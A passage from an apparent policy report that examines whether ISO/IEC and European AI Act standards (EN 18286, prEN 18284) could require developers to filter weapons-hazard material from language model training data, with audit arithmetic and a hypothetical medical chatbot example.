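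So a developer that relied only on the existing measures would have no reason to remove the recipe and a mild reason to keep it, although the formulas do not rule out filtering.

Compliance is another data quality characteristic that might support a filtering requirement. According to *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), the underlying data quality model defines data as compliant when their attributes adhere to standards, conventions or regulations in force. If a law banned certain weapons texts from training corpora, each such document would lower the compliance score. Without such a law, there would be no violations to count. A quality report could therefore use compliance to measure whether a legal duty to filter had been met, but the measure could not create that duty.

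Other organisations also treat data quality as separate from hazard. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists ten perspectives for evaluating AI safety. Data quality is one, while "addressing high-risk use and unintended use" and "control of toxic output" are separate entries. In May 2026, ETSI, a European body that writes standards for telecommunications and related fields, published 18 data quality metrics in *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026). According to IoT Insider, the metrics range from completeness and label quality to anonymity and confidentiality. None covers dangerous content.

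### Identifiability as a precedent

One characteristic in Part 2, identifiability, already treats certain content as a defect even when it is true and useful. It concerns whether someone could identify individuals from the data, directly or by combining attributes such as age, postcode and occupation. Japan AISI's examples of poor practice include keeping identifiable personal details, masking them incompletely and using reversible anonymisation.

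A patient's name and address in a medical dataset may be accurate, complete and up to date, and may even help a model make predictions, but they still count against the dataset because of what could happen to the patient. Similarly, the nerve agent recipe is good data, and the objection to it is the harm it could do to people outside the project. The strongest argument for including a hazard measure in the series is that "quality" in Part 2 can already include protecting third parties.

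The parallel also holds for items that become risky in combination. A postcode alone identifies nobody, and a paper on one step of a synthesis may be harmless without papers on the other steps. In both cases, judging items one at a time will miss some of the risk.

But identifiability has legal support that hazard lacks. Natale sorts the nine additional characteristics into technical, legal and "reality oriented" ones, and identifiability is the only one he calls legal. Privacy laws already make organisations responsible for personal data, so the measure corresponds to an existing duty. No comparable law defines hazardous training data. An organisation can also often delete a name and keep the rest of the record, whereas a synthesis route may not be worth keeping without its details.

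Identifiability is hard to measure, even with legal support. Jung and colleagues list its measure, the identifiability ratio, among those that software cannot calculate without expert judgement.

A newer ISO draft leaves this problem unsolved. *Information technology — Data usage* covers how to quantify the personal information in a dataset, but according to its abstract, it does not provide a way to define whether data are personal information or estimate how easily someone could identify a person with the help of outside data. The draft is advisory, and ISO members are still considering it.

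Drafters could write a hazard standard on the same pattern that specifies how to count hazardous data but not what qualifies as hazardous. This would have some value, since developers would at least report their figures in the same way. But each developer could still choose its own definition, and the one with the narrower definition would report the better figure.

### Building a hazard measure

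Organisations can add their own measures. The introduction to Part 2 allows them to extend or modify its data quality model, and Annex A, which is informative, covers how to design and document a measurement function. ISO/IEC 25024, which Part 2 incorporates by reference, also includes guidance for organisations that define their own measures, according to ISO.

A measure has to specify the property it concerns, the two quantities it counts, how someone obtains each quantity, and the function that combines them. For hazardous documents, the entries might read:

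| Entry | Residual hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Characteristic | Hazard, a new characteristic next to identifiability |
| Purpose | To show how much hazardous text remains after filtering |
| Unit | One document, after removal of duplicates |
| A | Documents in the filtered corpus that meet the written hazard criteria |
| B | All documents in the filtered corpus |
| Function | X = A / B |
| Interpretation | Between 0 and 1, with 0 the best |
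| Reference | The hazard criteria, with labelled examples |
| Method for A | Specialists read a random sample, or a classifier scores every document and specialists check its results |

X is the residual rate, so a developer could use it to set a numerical limit in a requirement under A.7.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, such as "X shall not exceed 0.01% for chemical weapons". An auditor who found a higher rate would have a finding, whereas the auditor could not tell from Alder's classifier threshold alone how much the classifier misses.

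A developer can lower the ratio by adding harmless documents, without removing any hazardous ones. If 200,000 hazardous documents remain in a corpus of about 990 million, the residual rate is about 0.02%. Adding another billion harmless documents halves the rate, but the model still trains on the same 200,000 hazardous ones. A drafter should therefore require developers to report the number of hazardous documents (A) alongside the ratio (X). Separate figures for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber material would also help, because a single overall rate could hide the fact that a developer had filtered only for biology.

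The measure could count either documents or tokens. Counting documents gives a 400-page manual the same weight as a forum post, though the manual conveys far more. Counting tokens would be fairer and would suit the token-by-token filters that Rathi and Radford tested, but specialists would have to mark the hazardous passages within each document, which is slower than giving each document a yes or no.

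Most of the difficulty is in filling in the entry for the reference. For ordinary measures, Jung and colleagues' software learns what good data look like from a clean sample, so nobody has to write the rules. They cite earlier work in three organisations, which found that identifying the rules took longer than any other step. A hazard measure would instead need a set of labelled hazardous documents broad enough to represent the whole subject, which few people could assemble or safely share.

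A language model might be an inexpensive way to obtain A, but it may misjudge some items. One of the measures that Jung and colleagues implemented uses a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge whether each value in a table is correct. It did well on deliberately corrupted tables. When half the values in a column contained typing errors, the score fell by 0.475, close to the 0.5 that a perfect judge would produce. The model also rejected about 1.7% of the values in the uncorrupted table, though some of these may have been wrong, since the table came from real hospital records.

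A false alarm rate near 1.7% is tolerable in a quality check on hospital records, but in a corpus where 0.02% of documents are hazardous, it would produce about 85 false alarms for every hazardous document. The developer would need specialists to review the flagged documents. Otherwise, the reported value of X would consist almost entirely of false alarms.

### What a random sample can show

The obvious check on X is for an auditor to draw documents at random from the filtered corpus and have specialists read them. The following numbers are hypothetical but plausible.

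A developer starts with 1 billion documents, of which 1 million (0.1%) are hazardous. The filter wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, or just under 10 million. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, is either 95% or 80%.

At 95% recall, 50,000 hazardous documents remain among about 989 million, a residual rate of about 0.005%. At 80% recall, 200,000 remain and the rate is about 0.02%. The filter with 95% recall also discards more than ten harmless documents for every hazardous one, even though it wrongly discards only 1% of harmless documents, because harmless documents are so much more common.

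The auditor then reads 4,000 random documents. The expected number of hazardous ones is 4,000 times the residual rate, and the chance of finding none is (1 − residual rate)^4000.

| | No filter | 80% recall | 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents left | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Residual rate | 0.1% | about 0.02% | about 0.005% |
| Expected hits in 4,000 documents | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
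| Chance of no hits | about 2% | about 45% | about 82% |

If the developer never filtered, an auditor who samples 4,000 documents has a 98% chance of finding at least one that is hazardous. Reviewing that many documents is also affordable, so a standard could reasonably require a sample of this size as a minimum check against false claims of filtering.

The audit sample cannot reliably distinguish a good filter from a weaker one. If the auditor failed any developer whose sample contained a hit, a filter with 95% recall would fail nearly one time in five, while a filter with 80% recall, which leaves four times as much hazardous text, would pass almost half the time. A clean sample is more likely to come from the better filter, but not by enough to justify a certificate.

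Statisticians have a shortcut for this, often called the rule of three. If a random sample of n documents contains no hits, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which is 0.075% for 4,000 documents. In the example, a filter that caught only about a quarter of the hazardous documents would leave that much behind, so a clean sample of this size cannot rule out a very poor filter. Such arithmetic has a precedent in standards. A contents list from the German standards body DIN, for a standard that appears to cover biometric testing, includes an annex on test size, with the "Rule of 3" and the number of comparisons needed to support a claimed error rate.

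Part 2 would need some adjustment to allow this. Natale describes its measures as mostly deterministic and suggests that later versions could add statistical methods. A deterministic measure, such as a count of the empty fields in a table, gives an exact answer. An estimate of X from a sample means little without the sample size and a margin of error, so the hazard measure would have to report both.

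A larger sample of 60,000 documents would help, because the auditor would expect about 12 hits at 80% recall and 3 at 95%. A rule that passed any developer with six or fewer hits would be right about 96% of the time in either case. Reviewing the sample at two minutes per document would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one specialist, and the developer may change its corpus several times a year.

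Human error is a further obstacle. If the readers wrongly flagged one harmless document in every thousand, they would report about 60 false hits in the sample of 60,000, alongside 3 or 12 real ones. A second specialist would have to review every flagged document, and the written criteria would have to be precise enough for the two to agree.

China's security requirements for generative AI set minimum pass rates for random samples of a training corpus. This approach suits illegal or offensive content that is common enough to turn up in a sample, but does little about rare content. The unfiltered corpus in this example is 99.9% free of hazardous documents, so it would meet even a 99% pass rate.

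An auditor could find more hazardous documents with the same sample of 4,000 by choosing where to draw it. Suppose the filter has two stages, as in *Deep Ignorance*, so that only about 8% of documents reach the classifier, and every surviving hazardous document is one that the classifier wrongly kept. The auditor could then sample only from the roughly 70 million documents that the classifier kept. The expected number of hazardous documents in the sample would be about 12 at 80% recall and 3 at 95%, as many as in 60,000 documents drawn from the whole corpus.

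The assumption is generous, because some hazardous documents will contain no term on the blocklist, perhaps because they use slang or another language. Sampling only the classifier's group would miss all of these. A sensible audit would sample documents from both groups and report the results separately.

### Testing the filter on known documents

The surest way to measure a filter's recall is to test it on documents the auditor already knows are hazardous. The auditor plants 1,000 of them in the raw corpus, the developer runs the filter as usual, and the auditor counts how many remain. About 50 would remain at 95% recall, and about 200 at 80%. Chance could shift these counts by roughly 14 and 25 documents respectively, too little to confuse the two filters. The auditor keeps a list of the planted documents, and before training the developer deletes any that remain.

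This is close to how Jung and colleagues recommend validating any data quality measure. They insert errors into a clean dataset and check that the score falls as the number of errors grows, and that it does not change for errors of a different kind. In their experiments they corrupted between 1% and 50% of the values in a column. A hazard test would have to work at far lower rates, so it should track what happens to each planted document instead of looking for a change in the overall score.

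The same test should include harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones, such as papers on vaccine design or pesticide safety. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect score by deleting every document on biology and chemistry. The auditor would report the share of hazardous documents caught and the share of harmless look-alikes removed, and a standard could set a minimum for the first and a maximum for the second.

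The result is reliable only if the planted documents resemble the ones the filter has to catch. Texts written by a language model might mislead the auditor because they are cleaner and more alike than scanned manuals and forum threads. Artificial test documents seem to have misled Anthropic's team too.

Specialists could instead label real documents from the raw corpus, but they would first have to find hazardous ones, most likely by searching for technical terms. A blocklist built from similar terms would catch nearly all of these documents, so the test would overstate the blocklist's recall. To reduce this bias, the auditor would need documents from other sources, such as expert collections or pages that only a different kind of classifier had flagged.

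The developer must not see the test documents in advance, because it could add them to its blocklist. The auditor would need to replace them regularly and store them as carefully as any other collection of weapons information. Neither Part 2 nor Part 3 assigns this work to anyone, and a certification firm would have trouble assembling such a collection by itself.

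## EN 18286: the European quality management standard that names data filtration

In October 2026, EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, so it overlaps with much of ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it names "data filtration" among the operations that providers must have procedures for, but it does not specify what they should filter out. Many of these providers build on a language model that another company trained.

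### How a harmonised standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set general goals, called essential requirements, and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure for these standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. EN 18286 has now completed every stage.

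| Stage | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a law | Request M/593, May 2023; amended version M/613, 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a technical committee write the text | Committee JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote | Draft of October 2025 |
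| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Vote closed in June 2026; adoption in July |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the law and the request | Officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and this standard again before citation |
| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The committee could not use M/613 to write rules for general-purpose AI models, because the request covers the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, including Article 17 on quality management.

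The Commission has limited influence over the content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 and explain the law to the experts, but they do not vote or draft. Commission staff assess the finished text, a task the Commission used to give to outside consultants. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it told the Ombudsman that it otherwise has no power to interfere with the technical content. It therefore could not insert a filtering clause at this point, even if it favoured filtering hazardous data.

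After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the essential requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A government could object if it thought EN 18286 too weak on weapons knowledge, but it would have to show that the AI Act itself requires more, and the Act does not mention removing weapons knowledge from training data.

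Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so outsiders have trouble testing the claim. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request to the Commission for more openness. The companies that would pay for filtering also employ many of the people who know how to do it. A committee needs these people's expertise, but the public has an interest in knowing who wrote a vague clause.

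### What the citation of EN 18286 gives a provider

The Commission made the citation in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The decision became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider of high-risk AI systems that implements the standard is now presumed to conform with Article 17.

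A provider that does not follow the standard must document and justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the law. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), so most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard.

The presumption covers only the provisions listed in an annex to the standard. In the enquiry draft, these are most of Article 17, the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring products after sale. The entry for risk management applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 of the Act. Article 10, on training data, is not listed because JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for it, prEN 18284.

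### Almost three and a half years for one standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and cited the result almost three and a half years later. The law and the technology both changed in that time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. *Deep Ignorance* appeared two years after the request, and Glarou and Jaggi's method three years after it.

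In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, these allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, with the aim of delivering the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026. Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, also reported that speed was a priority for both bodies. EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortcut, because the CEN/CENELEC record shows a separate vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026. It still took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation.

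The Council of the European Union (2026) also named the late preparation of standards among its reasons for amending the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, more than five years after the first request.

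If the Commission asked for a filtering standard at the end of 2026 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the reference would appear in the Official Journal in the spring of 2030. The work could go faster because the committee already exists. It could also go slower, because quality management was well understood and had an ISO model to copy, while hazardous training data is not well understood and has no such model. Either way, a standard that fixed a particular classifier or threshold during drafting would probably be out of date by the time it had legal force.

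### What the data clause requires

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) is the draft that national bodies circulated for public enquiry. JTC 21 could revise it afterwards, and it did change the scope statement. The draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, but CEN/CENELEC says the published edition is "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. A major change to the data clause is less likely because its list comes directly from the Act.

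Article 17(1)(f) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have "systems and procedures for data management". The draft's clause 8.5 repeats the article's list of operations: data acquisition, collection, analysis, labelling, storage, filtration, mining, aggregation and retention, and any other operation on the data "performed before and for the purpose of" placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The provider must also document processes for data requirements, planning, preparation and decommissioning. (An online copy of the draft prints this clause under the number 8.3, but its contents list and legal annex both give 8.5.)

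The draft's long section of definitions doesn't include "data filtration". The term's ordinary meaning would cover a procedure for removing duplicate pages or corrupted files as well as one for removing nerve agent recipes.

The clause also may well not require providers to filter. The same list includes data mining, and nobody would read it as requiring a provider to mine data without a reason. The closing words, about any other operation that is "performed", also suggest that a provider needs procedures only for the operations it carries out. An auditor could then ask a provider that filters to show its procedure, but would have much less to ask a provider that doesn't filter.

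The list opens with the words "as appropriate and proportionate to the risk of the AI system", which could help or hurt the case for filtering. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, including injury to health. Help with a biological weapon would be about as severe as harm can be, so a provider that recognised the risk could hardly call a careless procedure proportionate. But a provider that judged the probability to be tiny could use the same words to defend doing very little.

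The word "quality" supports filtering less in EN 18286 than in ISO/IEC 5259, under which a developer can define hazardous data as defective. EN 18286 ties quality to regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also includes customers' expectations, according to a note in EN 18286. A filter that customers want but the law doesn't require therefore falls outside EN 18286's definition of quality.

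Clause 8.5 is still stricter than its counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, which a company can exclude. The clause is in the main body of EN 18286, so a provider that claims conformity to the standard has to meet it. Birch, the imaginary developer that does not filter for hazards, would therefore need data management procedures, but it could conform with a procedure that removed spam and personal data and left every weapons document in place.

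### Deriving a filter for a medical chatbot

Other clauses can lead indirectly to a filtering duty, through the risks of the product. Suppose a company called Cedar sells hospitals a chatbot that suggests diagnoses and drug doses. Cedar licenses the underlying language model from Birch and fine-tunes it on clinical records bought from a hospital group.

The chatbot would probably be a high-risk AI system. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. Medical software that guides treatment often needs this assessment. A chatbot that only booked appointments would probably not be high-risk.

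#### Foreseeable misuse

Under Clause 8.3.2, Cedar must determine requirements for its system's intended purpose, "including reasonably foreseeable misuse". The draft takes its definition of such misuse from the Act, which defines it as use outside the intended purpose that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. One example is a doctor relying on the chatbot for a condition it doesn't cover.

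A user who asks how to grow and spread a pathogen is a harder case. The chatbot can provide a good deal of information about infectious disease, and Birch's model may contain more than Cedar has tested for. Still, if only hospital staff with accounts can use the product, Cedar could reasonably say that such requests will be very rare. It could add that a malicious user would gain nothing by using the hospital chatbot when Birch sells general access to the same model. This is a strong objection, because EN 18286 concerns the risk of Cedar's system, and the system adds little to the existing danger. The objection would be weaker if Cedar offered the chatbot free to the public, or if Birch sold its model only to vetted businesses.

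#### Risk control measures

Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system that aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. If Cedar accepts that the misuse is foreseeable and the risk too high, it must choose measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

One possible measure is to choose a model that never learned the dangerous material. Cedar could also train the chatbot to refuse questions outside medicine, limit access to verified clinicians, or monitor conversations. These alternatives are all cheaper for Cedar, and nothing in clause 8.1 favours filtering over them. Article 9 of the Act does put eliminating or reducing risks through design ahead of controlling them, which would support choosing a filtered model. But the article limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the design and development of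 its own system, or by supplying adequate technical information. Cedar might argue that it can't control what Birch's model learned. A regulator could answer that choosing the model was a design decision.

Filtering also has an unusually large downside for this product, because a medical chatbot needs to know biology. Cedar's requirements must not conflict with one another, and a strict limit on the chatbot's knowledge of pathogens could conflict with the accuracy doctors need to treat infections.

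#### Requirements that someone can verify

Under clause 8.3.2, the requirements must include those that follow from the chosen risk control measures. They must also be complete, unambiguous and "able to be verified or validated". This improves on ISO/IEC 42001, because a promise of "appropriate measures" would be hard to defend as unambiguous.

Cedar could write the requirement about the data or about the model. It could require that "the pretraining corpus contains no more than 0.01% hazardous documents", which is clear enough, but Cedar cannot verify this without access to Birch's corpus. Or it could require that "the model answers questions on hazardous biology no better than chance", which Cedar could verify with access to the model alone.

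#### Numerical limits in testing

Clause 8.4 requires test plans that suit the intended purpose and the misuse the provider has identified. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. Suppose Cedar writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and accepts the model if it answers no more than 28% correctly. A model that guesses will average 25% and pass about 99% of the time.

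A model at the level of Anthropic's unfiltered one (33.7%) would almost never pass, and a model at the level of its filtered one (30.8%) would pass only about 3% of the time. Cedar would have to find a better-filtered model or choose a higher limit. Either choice would conform, because the clause requires a limit but lets the provider set it. A limit of 40% would also formally conform, although an assessor might ask why Cedar had chosen it.

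The questions need as much care as the limit. If the longest answer were often correct, as on the original WMDP-Bio test, a model with no dangerous knowledge could fail Cedar's test by choosing the longest answers.

#### Suppliers

Clause 9.2 covers products, components, data and services that come from outside the provider. Its examples include training data and model training. Cedar must set criteria for choosing suppliers, ensure that their supplies meet its requirements, and decide how to verify this. It must also "ensure and document" that supplied items stay within the control of its quality management system.

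All of this works for the clinical records, because Cedar can inspect them, reject some, and require the hospital group to follow its rules. But hospital records contain almost nothing that a hazard filter would remove. Any weapons documents would be in the corpus that Birch used for pretraining.

### Where the chain breaks

Birch supplies Cedar with a finished model, which is a component under clause 9.2, but not with that corpus, so Cedar can't check the data. Clause 8.5 doesn't cover the data either, because its list ends with operations performed "for the purpose of" placing the AI system on the market. Birch collected and cleaned its data to make a general model, perhaps a year before Cedar thought of a chatbot, so it would be a stretch to say that Birch did this for the purpose of selling Cedar's product.

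Cedar can ask Birch for more. Clause 9.2 recommends that a provider tell its suppliers what it requires of their components and data, how it will decide whether to accept them, and what checks it plans to do at their premises. Inspecting Birch's corpus on site would be one such check. The clause uses "should" for all of this, however, and Birch doesn't have to agree.

The Act gives Cedar a somewhat better argument. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Cedar could use this to request a description of Birch's filtering. But the agreement only has to cover what Cedar needs to comply, and if Cedar can do so by blocking off-topic questions and restricting access, it doesn't need Birch to have filtered anything.

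So the legal duty under Article 17 falls on Cedar, which did not choose the pretraining data, and not on Birch, which chose the data but only supplied the model. The draft copied its definition of a provider from the Act, so the definition mentions developers of general-purpose AI models, but the draft's requirements concern "each AI system". Article 2 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lists providers that place AI systems on the market separately from those that place general-purpose AI models on the market. Birch could adopt EN 18286 voluntarily, but it would gain no presumption that it meets the duties for model developers, for which the Commission has not requested a standard.

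If Cedar trained its own medical model from scratch, Clause 8.5 would apply to every document in the corpus, and Cedar could not assign responsibility to a supplier. Such models tend to be small, however, and small models learn little about weapons, so the companies with full control over their data would mostly be those with the least reason to filter it.

The chain would be stronger if Birch sold its own medical chatbot. Clause 9.2 covers components that come from "outside or inside the provider", so Birch's medical team would have to set requirements for the pretraining team and check that they were met, as it would with an outside supplier. Birch would then have both the duty and the corpus. It could still choose refusals and access limits over filtering, but it could no longer claim that it was unable to filter.

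### What Cedar could still do

Cedar can't filter the training data of a model that Birch has already trained, but it can test the model before buying it. It could ask Alder's filtered model and Birch's model the same questions and make the results a criterion for choosing a supplier, as clause 9.2 allows. If a group of hospitals agreed on one test and one limit and wrote them into their contracts, they would put more pressure on Birch than a request from Cedar alone.

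How much the result matters depends on where the model runs. If Cedar keeps the model on its own servers, users can reach it only through the chatbot, and refusals and monitoring protect reasonably well. If Cedar installs the weights on hospital computers, someone who copied them could undo the refusal training by fine-tuning. Cedar would then have a much stronger reason to insist on a filtered model, and a risk assessment that treated the two arrangements alike would be hard to defend.

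Cedar would also have to repeat the test when Birch updated its model. Clause 9.3 requires a provider to review the consequences of changes to its system and to act on any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the last assessment. A new version of Birch's model might answer questions about pathogens far better than the old one while suggesting doses equally well. Cedar would notice this only if its test plan covered hazardous knowledge.

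Regulators could see all of this, because the documentation must be available to national authorities and to notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain products before sale. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company has much more say over who sees its records. An authority that read the files of twenty medical chatbots could find that they all relied on the same unfiltered model, a pattern that no single provider would have had reason to report.

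## prEN 18284 and the security standards: dataset rules aimed at bias, error and poisoning

prEN 18284, JTC 21's draft standard for Article 10 of the AI Act, is the most natural place among the European AI standards for a filtering clause, because it covers the contents of a dataset as well as the procedures around it. However, its planned checks are meant to detect bias, error and deliberate manipulation, and an accurate weapons document could pass all of them.

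### What Article 10 asks of a dataset

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems that involve training a model on data. Davenport (2025), who convenes the JTC 21 working group drafting the dataset standard, goes through the text paragraph by paragraph in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose, and lists eight subjects they must cover. The right-hand column below gives an example of each for Cedar and its hospital chatbot.

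| Item | Subject | What Cedar might look at |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Whether to train on discharge letters, laboratory results or both |
| (b) | How and where the data were collected | Whether hospitals gathered the records for treatment or for research |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Misspelt drug names |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether a billing code shows that the patient had the disease |
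| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Too few records of a rare disease |
| (f) | Biases that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Heart attack records that come mostly from men |
| (g) | Measures against those biases | Adding records from women |
| (h) | Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act | No records of children, though the chatbot will advise on them |

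A good answer in any row makes the chatbot better at its job or fairer to patients, but no row covers what else a user could learn from the model.

Item (f) concerns biases that affect health and safety, so it probably doesn't cover weapons information. Bias usually means a systematic skew, such as too few women in a set of heart records, and including a correct recipe for a nerve agent doesn't skew a corpus in that sense.

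Item (h) offers a better argument, because it concerns compliance with the whole Act. Suppose Cedar's risk management under Article 9 found that the chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen and that no other measure reduced the risk enough. Hazardous documents in the training data would then arguably be a shortcoming that prevents compliance. The argument works only if Cedar reaches that finding. Another JTC 21 project could make that finding more likely. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee planned to start work on a catalogue of AI risks in 2026. If the catalogue listed weapons uplift, a provider would find the risk harder to overlook.

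Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, all "in view of the intended purpose". As under ISO/IEC 5259, the error criterion would not exclude a synthesis route that works. The completeness criterion could even count against a crude filter, because a blocklist like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could remove much of the material on infectious disease from a medical dataset.

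Paragraph 3 also allows a provider to meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. This makes sense for representativeness, since Cedar can make up for a hospital with few elderly patients by adding records from another. A hazard rule would have to apply to each dataset separately, because adding more data does not remove a synthesis route.

Paragraph 4 requires data to reflect the place and setting where the system will operate, so records from Finland may not suit a hospital in Portugal. This requirement also concerns how well the system works.

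Article 10 does favour filtering in one respect, because the Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. Read literally, this includes the web text on which Birch pretrained its model, since Birch used that text to fit most of the parameters in Cedar's chatbot. The same text probably falls outside the data clause in EN 18286. A hazard rule under Article 10 would therefore at least cover the right documents, although Cedar would still have no practical way to examine them and a regulator might hesitate to demand that it do so.

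### The planned dataset standard

CEN/CENELEC describes prEN 18284 as guidance and requirements for creating and managing datasets, including design choices, collection and preparation. Its scope covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology, so it does not exclude language models. It is meant to provide metrics and methods for assessing quality characteristics "such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". These characteristics come from Article 10 and resemble those in ISO/IEC 5259. Hazard would be a new characteristic in either standard.

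Davenport gave the clause structure as it stood on 25 June 2025. Clauses 1 to 5 do not appear in his outline.

| Clause | Subject | Where hazard filtering could attach |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dataset governance, including planning and the link to quality management | Deciding which subjects to exclude before collecting anything |
| 7 | Raw data, including poisoned data (7.10) and debiasing (7.11) | The filter itself |
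| 8 | Annotations, including poisoned annotations (8.11) and debiasing (8.12) | Expert-written answers that convey dangerous knowledge |
| 9 | Dataset release | A statement of what the filter removed |
| 10 | Maintenance, including retirement | Updating the filter and disposing of the removed documents |
| 11 | Use of datasets, especially the independence of test data | Testing a hazard classifier on documents unlike its training examples |

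Clause 11 addresses overlap in meaning between training and test data, a problem that has already affected filtering. Davenport calls the absence of such overlap "semantic independence". A test question that merely rewords a training document measures the model's memory, even if the two share no sentence. A hazard classifier's score will also be too high if its test documents resemble the ones it learned from. A developer that followed clause 11 when testing its filter would have stronger evidence than Anthropic's team got from its artificial test documents.

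So filtering could fit into the structure at almost every stage, but the outline has no heading for it. An earlier overview by the same committee, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), had a similar focus. It connects Article 10 with ISO/IEC 5259 and other data quality standards, and discusses privacy law and access for disabled users at length. Its chapter on challenges has headings for stakeholders, context, critical infrastructure, ethics and regulation, interoperability and the volume of data.

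### How the bias standard supports it

Clauses 7.11 and 8.12 are cross-references to a second draft, prEN 18283, on managing bias. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission formally requested this standard so that it would help providers apply the Act's rules on data. In Davenport's outline, it covers how bias appears, examples, management requirements, ways to assess bias in datasets, measures of bias, and methods for reducing bias or its impact. He marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed".

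The draft covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, judged by that party's own specification of the system. This helps a developer that filters. A corpus without weapons chemistry under-represents that subject, but if Alder has written the exclusion into its specification, the gap is intended and falls outside the bias standard.

The bias standard would still cover the filter's side effects. Suppose Alder's classifier flags many papers on tropical diseases because they share terms with papers on biological weapons. Its model might then give worse medical advice to people in countries where those diseases are common. Alder did not intend this, so a bias assessment ought to find it. A filtering rule should therefore also refer to the bias standard, as a check on filters that remove too much.

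### Where the draft stands

The *CEN and CENELEC Annual Report 2025* states that the dataset standard went to public enquiry in November 2025. This is almost certainly a mix-up with the quality management standard, prEN 18286, whose number differs by one digit. CEN/CENELEC lists prEN 18286 as entering enquiry on 30 October 2025. ETUC's December newsletter says that draft was the first under the Commission's request to reach enquiry, and describes the dataset standard as "work in progress" with a working draft still to come.

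The next edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that experts reviewed the dataset and bias drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in early January. They were still adjusting both in February and hoped to submit them to the Commission by 15 June. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development. The Commission assesses each draft before public enquiry, which lasts about three months, so a draft on that schedule could not have completed a vote by July.

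The enquiry could also go badly. According to ETUC, the draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote because too few national members voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. If prEN 18284 entered enquiry in the autumn of 2026 and took as long, the Commission would cite it only weeks before the duties for listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027.

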